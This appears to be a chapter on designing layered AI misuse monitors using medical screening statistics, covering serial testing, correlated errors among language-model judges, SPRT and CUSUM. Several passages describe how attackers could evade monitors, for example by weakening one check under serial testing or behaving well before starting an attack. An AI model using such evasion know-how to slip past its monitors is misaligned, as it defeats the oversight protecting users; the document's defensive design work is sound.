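*Expanded Screening of One Million Swedish Babies with R4S and CLIR* reports a sensitivity of 98.7% and a predictive value of 47% over the whole period, rising to 58% by the end. Second-tier tests and better software together produced the improvement, so it's hard to say how much each contributed.

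Many programmes still contact families too early. *Historical Perspectives, Classification and Diagnostic Approaches of Inborn Errors of Metabolism*, a 2026 meta-analysis, reports a predictive value of 12.8% for the first test and recommends that laboratories run the second test automatically, before they notify anyone. An AI company can likewise pass a flagged exchange to a stronger classifier before notifying anyone. A false alarm that the classifier clears quickly has almost no effect on the user, so the company can accept many more false alarms at this stage than at one that interrupts someone's work.

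### Letting past results decide the next test

The examples so far concern a single episode of testing. Cervical screening follows the same person for decades, so it is the closest medical parallel to escalating checks on one user. It relies on three procedures: a test for human papillomavirus (HPV), the infection that precedes nearly all cervical cancer; cytology, which examines cells under a microscope; and colposcopy, a magnified examination of the cervix, usually with a biopsy.

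*2019 ASCCP Risk-Based Management Consensus Guidelines* (Perkins, Guido et al., 2020) sets out the current approach in the United States. It combines a patient's current and past test results to estimate their risk of severe precancer or cancer (CIN 3+), and bases the action on that risk. Earlier guidelines mostly linked each test result directly to an action.

| Estimated risk of CIN 3+ | Recommended next step |
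|---|---|
| Below 0.15% over five years | Routine test in five years |
| 0.15% to 0.55% over five years | Test in three years |
| At least 0.55% over five years, but below 4% now | Test in one year |
| 4% to 25% now | Colposcopy |
| 25% to 60% now | Colposcopy or immediate treatment |
| 60% or more now | Immediate treatment preferred |

Treatment without a biopsy is an option only for patients who are at least 25 and not pregnant. *Persistent High-Risk HPV Positivity Without Confirmed CIN2+*, a review from October 2026, gives the same thresholds.

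The same test result can lead to different actions depending on the patient's history. Suppose a patient tests positive for HPV and has slightly abnormal cells. If her history is unknown, her immediate risk is 4.2% and she should have a colposcopy. If she had a negative HPV test within about the last five years, her risk is roughly 2% and she should come back in a year. If she has the same result a year after a colposcopy that found nothing serious, her risk is 3.1% and she can also wait a year, but she would need a colposcopy if her next result were abnormal.

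Weak signs can also add up. A positive HPV test with normal cells carries an immediate risk of 2.1%, which is too low for colposcopy. The same result at two consecutive annual visits raises the risk to just over 4%, which is high enough.

The cut-off for colposcopy is a 4% risk, whatever the patient's history. History changes which test results put a patient at that risk. Perkins and colleagues call this principle "equal management for equal risk". Similarly, a flag from one AI monitor can justify a lower score threshold on the next without changing the standard for blocking.

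The guidelines count past results only as far as they predict disease. A recent negative HPV test roughly halves the risk attached to a new abnormal result. A recent normal cytology result doesn't lower that risk by a similar amount, so the guidelines don't use it to relax later checks. An AI company that keeps a record of clean results should likewise assess the monitor that produced them.

Using past results can also reduce the total amount of checking. The guidelines estimate that the new approach sends 8.3% of patients to colposcopy over two rounds of screening, compared with 9.8% under the previous recommendations. A monitoring system that records only suspicious behaviour would miss this reduction.

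The committee set its thresholds mostly by taking results for which doctors already accepted a certain response, measuring the risk those patients faced, and applying the same response to everyone at that risk, rather than by putting a value on each outcome. AI companies could use this method when they can't estimate how bad each kind of error would be. They could pick a kind of case where almost everyone agrees on the response, estimate how often such cases are harmful, and use that figure as the cut-off for giving the same response in other cases. But any bias in existing practice carries over into the new rule, and the tuberculosis study described earlier found that doctors' stated thresholds were many times higher than the calculated ones.

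The method also needs good risk estimates. The American estimates come from more than 1.5 million patients of one Californian health provider, and the National Cancer Institute publishes them with sample sizes and confidence intervals. Perkins and colleagues report that the estimates also apply to other American populations, but they may not apply elsewhere. *Risk assessment in a Chinese cohort of 96 318 females* found an immediate risk of 1.42% among women tested at a hospital in Wuhan, about three times the 0.46% in California. An AI company could make a similar mistake by applying risk estimates from its chat users to software developers.

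### How a person returns to routine screening

Cervical screening has rules for when closer checks end. In England, a person who tests positive for HPV but has normal cells is tested again at 12 months and, if still positive, at 24 months. *Providing a quality colposcopy clinic* states that a negative result on either repeat test returns the person to routine screening, while a third positive leads to colposcopy even if the cells still look normal.

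The return to the normal screening interval can be gradual. *Introduction and programme policy*, the English guidance updated in July 2025, normally sets the next test five years after a negative HPV result. People under 50 who test negative after a previous positive result wait three years instead, and a second negative result then moves them to five.

A Dutch trial supports this caution. Inturrisi, Rozendaal and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of cervical precancer among HPV–negative women in the Netherlands*, followed women for 14 years after a screening round. Women with a negative HPV test had a 14-year CIN 3+ risk of 0.48%, but the risk was 2.36% if their previous test had been positive. The second figure is uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.2% to 4.6%) because the whole trial recorded only 62 cases.

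Each further negative result lowers the risk, but by less than the one before. *Impact of repeatedly screening negative on cervical cancer risk* found eight times as many cases of CIN 3+ in the first round of screening as in a fifth round after four negative results.

Some patients never return to the routine schedule. The 2012 American guidelines allowed people treated for precancer to go back to testing every five years. The 2019 guidelines call for testing every three years for at least 25 years, because newer data show that these patients' risk stays raised for at least that long. An AI company would need similar follow-up data to justify keeping an account under closer watch indefinitely.

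### How false alarms add up

Repeated screening raises a false alarm for a large share of healthy people. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, using almost 3 million breast X-ray examinations of 903,495 American women. They counted a recall for more tests as a false positive if no cancer was diagnosed within a year and before the next screening.

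| Screening schedule over ten years | At least one false recall | At least one false biopsy recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Every year, standard digital mammography | 56.3% | 11.7% |
| Every year, 3D mammography | 49.6% | 11.2% |
| Every two years, standard digital mammography | 38.1% | 6.7% |
| Every two years, 3D mammography | 35.7% | 6.6% |

About 8.2% of annual examinations with standard digital mammography led to a false recall. If errors were independent from year to year, ten examinations would give a 57.5% chance of at least one false recall, close to the 56.3% that Ho and colleagues estimated. But the chance varied widely with breast density. Among women in their forties who had 3D mammography every year, it ranged from 31% for those with the least dense breast tissue to 67% for those with the densest.

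The second stage spares most of these women a biopsy, since far fewer get a false biopsy recommendation than a false recall. But the extra imaging is a burden and can cause anxiety. Halving the number of examinations reduced false recalls more than switching to the newer technology did. The design of the programme also affects the false-positive rate. *Risk of breast cancer after false‐positive results in mammographic screening* cites a European estimate of a 20% false-positive risk after ten examinations over twenty years, far below the American figures.

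Follow-up can also spread beyond the original question. An "incidental finding" is a result that calls for action but is unrelated to the reason for the test. Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) surveyed 376 American doctors for *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*. Almost all had seen such findings set off chains of further tests and treatment, and 59% had seen a chain uncover a cancer. At least once a month, 31% saw a chain that found nothing important, while 15% saw one that found something useful. About 87% said these chains had harmed their patients, most often through worry, the burden of treatment or expense.

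These are doctors' recollections, and fewer than half of the eligible doctors replied. *Assessment of Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Routine Testing* instead used Medicare claims, which don't depend on memory, to study healthy older adults. It found that routine heart tracings and urine tests were associated with further laboratory tests, scans and procedures.

In their most recent case, 59% of the doctors followed up because the finding seemed clinically important, but 44% cited local custom and 31% feared a lawsuit. More than half knew of no guideline to follow. A reviewer at an AI company who opens a user's full history because of one flag could face the same situation. A long history is likely to contain something else that looks odd, and the reviewer may worry more about missing an attacker than about bothering a legitimate user. Before the review starts, the company would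 need rules for when to stop.

### Where AI users differ from patients

The product rules and the effect of the base rate hold for any pair of checks, so they apply unchanged to AI monitoring. Other parts of medical practice depend on facts about disease.

Cervical screening can respond to many mild abnormalities by waiting a year, because at least ten years seem to pass between HPV infection and cancer, according to *Cervical screening*, the English guidance for laboratories. AI monitoring can have much less time, because an agent can steal and send out data in a single run. Waiting for a second warning sign may make sense when suspicion about an account builds slowly, but it is a poor response to one dangerous command.

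Medicine also has reference standards, such as a biopsy or a cancer registry, that can show whether a warning was right. For an AI monitor, the nearest equivalent is often a person who reads the same conversation and has to guess what the user intended. Medical standards are imperfect too, and the American committee measured risk by CIN 3+ partly because pathologists agree on that diagnosis more often than on the next milder grade. But without a good standard, a company cannot be sure of the sensitivities and false positive rates it puts into the formulas, especially if it investigates only the cases its monitors flag.

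The most important difference is that attackers try to evade monitors, while patients do not try to evade tests. Serial testing helps attackers because they need to get past only one of the two checks. Suppose attackers in the running example find a trick that cuts the second monitor's sensitivity from 90% to 30% and leaves the first monitor unaffected. Serial testing then catches 27 of the 100 harmful exchanges instead of 81, while parallel testing still catches 93. A compromise is to require flags from both monitors in ordinary cases but let a very high score from either one suffice.

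The number of exchanges that both monitors flag would fall from 181 to 127. The company could easily mistake this for a drop in misuse and not notice the trick.

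## Checks that make the same mistakes

The two monitors in the running example have so far made their mistakes independently, but real tests often make the same ones. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,309 adults with symptoms who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 who did not have cancer, 129 tested positive the first time. On the second test, 63 of those 129 were positive again, compared with 48 of the other 1,170. If the errors had been independent, only about 11 of the 129 would have tested positive again.

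The test detects traces of blood, and someone who bleeds for a harmless reason will probably bleed again. Of the 71 people who tested positive both times, eight (11%) had cancer and 63 were false alarms. If only 11 false alarms had been repeated, the figure would have been 42%.

When two checks share errors like this, they are *conditionally dependent*. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* explains that the second check's sensitivity and specificity then depend on whether the first result was positive or negative.

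### The formula for dependent checks

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, use a correction that they credit to a 1985 paper by Vacek. It adds a *covariance* to each product in the serial testing rule:

share of harmful cases that both checks flag = S1 × S2 + cov(harmful)

share of harmless cases that both checks flag = F1 × F2 + cov(harmless)

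Each covariance is the gap between how often both checks flag a case and how often they would do so if they were independent. When the dependence is positive, which is the usual situation, the covariance has an upper limit, because two checks can't agree on a flag more often than the less active of them raises one. For harmless cases, that limit is the smaller of F1 and F2, minus F1 × F2. To compare pairs of checks with different error rates, statisticians convert the covariance into a correlation:

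correlation = cov(harmless) / √(F1 × (1 − F1) × F2 × (1 − F2))

The correlation for harmful cases has the same form, with sensitivities in place of false positive rates.

*Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) shows that dependence among healthy animals lowers the specificity of serial testing, while dependence among infected animals lowers the sensitivity of parallel testing. An AI company that requires two flags therefore has to worry about shared false alarms, and one that accepts either flag has to worry about shared misses.

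### The running example with shared false alarms

Suppose the second monitor still flags 1% of all harmless exchanges, but flags 20% of those that the first monitor wrongly flagged. Then 0.2% of harmless exchanges get two flags. If the monitors' errors were independent, only 0.01% would, and the covariance adds the other 0.19 percentage points. The number of harmless exchanges with two flags rises from 100 to about 2,000, and the positive predictive value falls from 45% to about 4%.

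Testing the second monitor alone would not reveal the problem, because its false positive rate on general traffic is still 1%. The table shows how quickly shared mistakes weaken a second flag as evidence, assuming the monitors' results on harmful exchanges stay independent.

| Correlation on harmless exchanges | First monitor's false alarms that the second repeats | Harmless exchanges with two flags | Positive predictive value | Likelihood ratio of the second flag |
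|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100 | 45% | 90 |
| 0.05 | 6% | 600 | 12% | 15 |
| 0.19 | 20% | 2,000 | 4% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5,000 | 1.6% | 1.8 |

Two monitors with independent errors would both flag a harmless exchange only once in 10,000. That rate is so low that even a tiny covariance, such as one from a correlation of 0.19, can multiply it by 20. By contrast, *Understanding the effects of conditional dependence in research studies* (2016) found in simulations that ignoring dependence generally caused little bias in the statistical models it examined.

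Shared false alarms can also make the second check not worth using. With independent errors, an exchange that the first monitor flagged and the second cleared had odds of harm of about 1 to 1,100, just low enough to let through. With shared false alarms, the second monitor clears the same 9 harmful exchanges but only about 8,000 harmless ones. The odds rise to 1 to 889, above the 1 to 1,000 cut-off, so the operator should block the exchange even if the second monitor clears it. Under the earlier costs, following the second monitor has a net benefit of about 78,990, compared with 80,001 for blocking everything the first monitor flags. The second check stops being worthwhile once it repeats about 10% of the first monitor's false alarms, a correlation of only 0.09.

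If the monitors' results on harmful exchanges are also correlated at 0.19, the second monitor clears about 7 harmful exchanges instead of 9. Following it then gives a net benefit of about 80,700, slightly more than blocking every flagged exchange would. An operator therefore needs to estimate both covariances before deciding.

Some of this dependence arises because some cases are easier to detect than others. Dendukuri and Joseph give the example of a parasite that is easier to see under a microscope in a heavily infected patient. If another test is also better at detecting heavy infections, the two tests will tend to catch the same patients. Similarly, two monitors may both catch a blunt request for a weapon and both miss a disguised one. They may also share false alarms. A lecturer who pastes malicious code into a harmless question about defending against it could trigger a false alarm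 from any monitor that reads the text.

### Do language models err on the same cases?

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts how Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, as engineers had hoped. They found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Language models also have similar training, since developers draw on much of the same text and use similar methods.

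*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers and similar size.

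Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion by measuring how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would predict. Across 130 models, the more accurate ones made mistakes that were more alike, even when they came from different developers.

Newer models also tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where they were less accurate, the correlation was 0.60.

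A standard formula turns such a correlation into an *effective number* of independent judges. For k judges with an average error correlation r, it is

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three judges with a correlation of 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with more than 99.9% for nine independent judges of the same accuracy. The effective number of judges measures how much evidence the votes contain, but doesn't by itself predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

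A majority vote can even be less accurate than one good model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the others outvoted it too often. Models also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

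These tasks all differ from finding rare harm in ordinary traffic, so the correlations should not go straight into the table above. But they make independence a poor starting assumption for two monitors built on language models. Even a much smaller false-alarm correlation would spoil the second check in the running example.

### When a model judges its own family

A model that checks another model's work can make the same mistakes as that model or other monitors. Kim and colleagues used one model as a judge, with its own answers as the answer key for marking other models. The judge accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same error. It therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

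Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model got 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

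AI companies often build monitors from their own models. If an agent treats an unsafe action as safe, a monitor from the same model family may make the same mistake.

A monitor bought from another company may still make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports no detectable difference in error correlation between same-family pairs and other pairs on estimation questions. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three of Google's Gemini models. When they paired a leading model with a small open-weight model, which anyone can download, the average fell to 0.07.

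### Checks that use different evidence

Another option is a second check that works from different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with three classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get help with weapons. One was a probe that reads the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4. The other two were external classifiers, separate language models that read the text of the exchange, one about a third the size of the other. The researchers set every classifier to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations and combined the scores of different pairs.

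Together, the probe and the larger external classifier stopped the most attacks. Combining the two external classifiers helped only modestly, although it needed more computing. Cunningham and colleagues compared how the classifiers ranked the attack attempts by suspiciousness. The rankings of the probe and the larger external classifier were less correlated than those of the two external classifiers, even though the training exchanges came from the same source. Anthropic's production system also combines a probe with an external classifier.

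The probe was also more accurate than the smaller external classifier on its own, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They combined a probe with a small language model that performed worse than the probe, and the pair still performed better than either alone. Cunningham and colleagues measured the correlation only on attack attempts, so their result suggests that the probe misses different attacks, but not that its false alarms fall on different users.

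A second check whose false alarms differ from the first monitor's can be more useful than one with fewer false alarms. In the running example, suppose two candidates for the second check both have 90% sensitivity. One is similar to the first monitor. It flags only 0.5% of all harmless exchanges but repeats 20% of the first monitor's false alarms. The other works differently and flags 3% of harmless exchanges, independently of the first monitor. The similar check is better on its own, but as a second check it leaves about 2,000 harmless exchanges with two flags, while the different check leaves about 300.

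Safeguards that work differently can still make the same mistakes. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards, including text filters, a classifier and two probes, on older open-weight models. They recorded which harmful requests attackers could get past each one. No two safeguards' results were detectably more or less similar than the results of two separate runs of the same attack on an unprotected model. Some requests were easier to get answered than others, and this explained 71% of the association among the pairs that did not include the classifier.

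In other studies, difficulty explained much less. Hossain and colleagues found that adjusting for it left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged on their main dataset. This matters when choosing a remedy, because if two monitors fail together on cases that are hard for any monitor, replacing one of them may not help much.

### How to measure the overlap

The most direct method is to run both checks on the same cases and count how often they agree. Fanshawe and colleagues recommend publishing a table that lists each combination of results against the true condition. *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis* estimates the dependence as the observed agreement minus the agreement that independent tests would produce.

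The sample should be random and include exchanges the first monitor did not flag. Suppose a company runs the second monitor only on flagged traffic and finds that it flags 20% of the harmless exchanges there. The company can't tell whether the monitor flags 20% of all harmless exchanges or repeats the first monitor's mistakes. It could raise the monitor's threshold in the first case, but might need a different kind of monitor in the second. Random checks can also reduce the bias that comes from investigating only flagged cases.

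In the running example, a random sample of 10,000 exchanges would contain about 100 false alarms from each monitor. Both monitors would flag about one harmless exchange if their errors were independent, and about 20 if the second monitor repeated a fifth of the first one's false alarms. That difference would be easy to see. People would need to read only the few exchanges that both monitors flagged, because almost all the others are harmless. The second monitor would have to run about 10,000 times, roughly as many as the pipeline already needs for a million exchanges.

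The same sample would contain only about one harmful exchange, so it would reveal almost nothing about shared misses. To measure those, a company needs to run both monitors on the same collection of known attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that tailoring a new attack to each safeguard instead tests whether the same harmful requests can get past each of them. They also found that separate measurements predicted the complete system would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. A company should therefore test the complete pipeline as well as its parts.

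### When the more different check is less accurate

Low correlation between monitors can be a sign of poor quality. A monitor that guesses at random shares few mistakes with other monitors, but it adds no information. *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) found that weakly correlated monitors were often less skilled, and that combinations chosen for low correlation did not beat the best single monitor.

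Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to six leading ones. The combined group's errors were more independent than those of any other group they compared. Its majority vote was right on 91.5% of general questions, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies. But it did better than those three on the safety dataset, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

To choose a second check for a particular pipeline, a company can test each candidate together with the first monitor on the same labelled cases, and count what each pair catches and what it wrongly flags. It should then confirm the choice on a different set of cases, because the best of many pairs may have scored best by luck.

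Suppose the different check in the running example has a sensitivity of 85% instead of 90%. Together with the first monitor, it catches 76 or 77 harmful exchanges instead of 81, but 1,700 fewer harmless ones get two flags than with the similar check. The different check is therefore better if missing a harmful exchange is less than about 380 times as bad as a false alarm. For blocking a reply, the example puts this ratio at 1,000, so the similar check is better, and blocking every exchange that the first monitor flags is better still. Closing an account by mistake does the user much more damage, so the ratio could easily be below 380, in which case the company should choose the different check despite its lower sensitivity.

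## Adding up evidence with sequential tests

The pipelines described so far apply two or three checks to a case and then act. An agent's run can contain hundreds of steps, and a monitor that scores each one produces a long series of weak signs that may not justify a response individually. The operator needs a way to add them up and a rule for when to stop collecting evidence.

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) introduced the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), which adds up evidence one observation at a time and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower boundary. Some cascades of classifiers use the SPRT to decide whether to run another stage.

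### The running total and its two boundaries

The SPRT compares two hypotheses, here that a run is harmful and that it is harmless. The operator has to know how probable each observation is under both hypotheses. Suppose a detector fires on 20% of steps in a harmful run and 5% of steps in a harmless one. A firing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and a silent step has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.95, or about 0.84.

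If the steps are conditionally independent, the likelihood ratio of the run so far is the product of the ratios of its steps. Adding logarithms gives the same answer as multiplying ratios and is easier to follow:

total after n steps = log(ratio of step 1) + log(ratio of step 2) + … + log(ratio of step n)

In natural logarithms, each firing adds 1.39 to the total and each silent step subtracts 0.17. One firing therefore outweighs about eight silent steps.

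The boundaries depend on how many errors the operator will tolerate. Let α be the share of harmless runs that the test may flag, and β the share of harmful runs that it may miss. Wald's boundaries are

upper boundary = log((1 − β) / α)

lower boundary = log(β / (1 − α))

If the operator tolerates a false alarm rate of 0.1% and a miss rate of 10%, the upper boundary is log 900, or 6.80, and the lower boundary is log 0.1001, or −2.30. The operator flags the run once the total reaches the upper boundary, clears it once the total reaches the lower one, and otherwise looks at the next step.

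| Results so far | Likelihood ratio of the run | Total | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 firings in a row | 256 | 5.55 | Keep looking |
| 5 firings in a row | 1,024 | 6.93 | Flag |
| 3 firings and 17 silent steps | 3.4 | 1.24 | Keep looking |
| 1 firing and 14 silent steps | 0.36 | −1.02 | Keep looking |
| 14 silent steps | 0.09 | −2.41 | Clear |

*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, derives the boundaries in a short proof. Any sequence of results that reaches the upper boundary is at least 900 times as probable in a harmful run as in a harmless one, so a harmless run is at most 1/900 as likely as a harmful run to reach it. If harmful runs reach it 90% of the time, harmless ones reach it at most 0.1% of the time. The same reasoning with the hypotheses swapped gives the lower boundary.

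### What a suspicious step changes

A suspicious step moves the total toward the upper boundary, which stays at 900 to 1. After four firings, one more is enough to flag the run because the first four have supplied most of the evidence needed. An operator who also lowered the boundary after each firing would count the firings twice.

A flag from a different monitor is added to the total in the same way. The first monitor in the running example has a likelihood ratio of 90, so its flag adds 4.50 if its errors are independent of the detector's. The detector would then need to fire only twice in a row to reach the boundary, instead of five times, and it would take 40 silent steps in a row to clear the run, instead of 14.

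Each step on which the detector does not fire is evidence that the run is harmless, and a rule that counts only warnings ignores this evidence. Suppose an operator flags any run in which the detector has fired five times in total. In a harmless run of 200 steps, the detector fires about 10 times on average, so this rule would flag 97% of such runs. Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks in total has the same weakness in principle, but at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a harmless run would typically need about 5,000 classified actions to reach it.

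The SPRT's error rates don't account for the base rate. If 1 in 10,000 runs is harmful and the test has exactly the error rates above, the odds that a flagged run is harmful are 900 to 9,999, a probability of about 8%. The operator can include the base rate by adding the logarithm of the prior odds to the total, then comparing the result with the standard for a particular response.

### Why the SPRT needs so few steps

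In *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved that no other test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whether the case is harmful or harmless. The MIT notes describe this result as unexpectedly strong because even a test that takes longer on harmless cases can't, at those error rates, decide sooner on average on harmful ones.

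The theorem requires observations that are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, and each hypothesis must specify that distribution completely. For a detector, the hypothesis must give an exact rate, such as "the detector fires on 20% of steps", rather than just "the detector fires more often than usual".

The average number of steps follows from *Wald's identity*, which states that the average total at the end equals the average number of steps multiplied by the average change per step. In the example, the total rises by about 0.14 per step in a harmful run and falls by about 0.09 in a harmless one. If the total ended exactly on a boundary, the test would take an average of 42 steps for harmful runs and 24 for harmless ones. A fixed-length test with the same error rates would need about 80 steps of every run. The SPRT needs fewer steps only on average, however. With an ambiguous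 run, the test can take more than 80 steps, or the run can end before the total reaches either boundary. The operator needs a separate rule for runs that end undecided.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a similar reduction in software testing, where using the SPRT to test whether a change to an AI agent had made it less reliable cut the number of trials by 78%.

The total usually jumps past a boundary instead of landing on it. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, explain that Wald's formulas ignore this, so they do not guarantee either error rate. The false alarm rate can be as high as α / (1 − β), and the miss rate as high as β / (1 − α). In the example these limits are 0.11% and 10.01%, so the difference from the 0.1% and 10% targets hardly matters. An operator who needs a firm guarantee can use log(1/α)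 and log β as the boundaries. The upper boundary then rises to log 1,000, or 6.91, and five firings in a row still reach it.

### When an agent starts harmless and then changes

The SPRT assumes that a run is harmful or harmless from beginning to end. But an agent may work normally until it reads a web page containing malicious instructions, and an account may have years of innocent use before someone steals it. An operator who stopped watching once the SPRT cleared a run would miss any later change, so an attacker could behave well for 14 steps and then begin the attack.

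Removing the lower boundary does not solve the problem, because good behaviour before the change would delay detection of bad behaviour after it. After 100 steps in which the detector did not fire, the total would be about −17, and the detector would then have to fire 18 times in a row for the total to reach the upper boundary.

Page proposed a remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum procedure or *CUSUM*, which keeps the running total from falling below zero:

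new total = max(0, old total + log(ratio of the new step))

The test raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 6.80, five firings in a row trigger an alarm even after 100 or 10,000 silent steps. Silent steps still cancel earlier firings, but they do not offset later ones.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains why this works. Before the change, the average log-likelihood ratio is negative, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the change, the average is positive and the total climbs. In one example, a noisy measurement with a standard deviation of 1 has a mean of 0 for the first 500 observations and 0.1 afterwards, a shift too small to see on a graph. A CUSUM with a threshold of 2 detected it after 60 observations. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but also caused a false alarm at observation 112.

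This trade-off between delay and false alarms is unavoidable. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) measures false alarms by the average time until one occurs, or by its reciprocal, the *false alarm rate*, because a single probability cannot describe false alarms in an endless stream of activity. The delay is roughly the threshold divided by the average rise per step after the change, and that rise is 0.14 in the example.

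| Threshold | Guaranteed average number of steps before a false alarm | Approximate average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| log 100 = 4.61 | At least 100 | 33 |
| log 900 = 6.80 | At least 900 | 49 |
| log 10,000 = 9.21 | At least 10,000 | 66 |
| log 100,000 = 11.51 | At least 100,000 | 82 |

The guarantee is conservative, since at a threshold of 6.80 this detector would actually go about 16,000 steps between false alarms. Making the guarantee ten times stronger adds about 16 steps of delay, which matters little when harm builds up slowly. The added delay may be too much in a case like the phishing run that Pramod and colleagues describe, where 54 messages separate the first draft of the email from the message that sends out the stolen data. An average delay of 49 steps would just fit within that gap, while 66 would be too long.

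In 1971, Lorden proposed judging a procedure by its average delay when the change comes at the worst possible moment, after the worst possible history. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) describes his proof that CUSUM comes close to the shortest possible delay by this standard when false alarms are rare. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) recounts Moustakides's later proof that CUSUM is exactly optimal by the same standard. The standard is pessimistic for a machine that wears out, but it suits a monitor facing an attacker who can choose when to begin and how to behave beforehand.

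A less pessimistic standard, due to Pollak, considers the worst moment for the change but averages over the histories that could precede it. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) describes continuing work on optimal procedures under that standard. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a relative of CUSUM, plays a large part in this work. It sums the evidence over every possible starting point for the change instead of using only the one with the strongest evidence.

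CUSUM is also the wrong test for harm done in a single step. Xie and colleagues note that the older *Shewhart chart*, which compares each observation with a threshold and ignores earlier ones, gives the best chance of catching a change as soon as it occurs. An operator can run both, using a high threshold on each step to catch one disastrous command and a CUSUM to catch a series of mildly suspicious ones. Researchers have begun to apply CUSUM to language models. For example, *SafeDream* (2026) applies it to conversations, and *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) applies it to agents' runs.

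### Looking again and again

A monitor that makes a new decision at every step has many chances to be wrong. If the false alarm rate is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63% after 100 steps, as with the user who sent 100 exchanges, and over 99% after 500.

One remedy is to divide the tolerated error among the steps. A false alarm rate of 0.01% per step keeps the total below 1% over 100 steps. But the operator has to know the number of steps in advance, and weak signs never cross such a strict threshold.

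Repeatedly testing a growing body of evidence causes a related problem. Scientists who check their results as data come in, and stop as soon as the results look significant, will eventually find an apparent effect even if there is none. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces warnings about this back to the 1940s, when Feller noticed it in research on extrasensory perception. It cites an anonymous survey of more than 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to looking at their results before deciding whether to collect more data. A reviewer who keeps reading a user's history until something looks wrong makes the same mistake.

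Ramdas and colleagues recommend using an *e-process*, a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever the operator stops. It is never negative, and if the run is harmless, its expected value when the operator stops is at most 1, no matter what stopping rule the operator uses.

They explain it as a bet. Imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every step. For each unit staked, the bet returns 4 units if the detector fires and 0.842 if it stays silent. In a harmless run, the average return is

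0.05 × 4 + 0.95 × 0.842 = 1

The gambler therefore breaks even on average, however long the run lasts and whenever the betting stops. Suppose the gambler plans to stop at 1,000 units. If the chance of reaching that total in a harmless run were more than 1 in 1,000, the gambler would end with more than one unit on average, which is impossible at fair odds. So the chance of ever reaching 1,000 is at most 0.1%. More generally, the probability that an e-process ever reaches 1/α in a harmless run is at most α, a result known as *Ville's inequality*.

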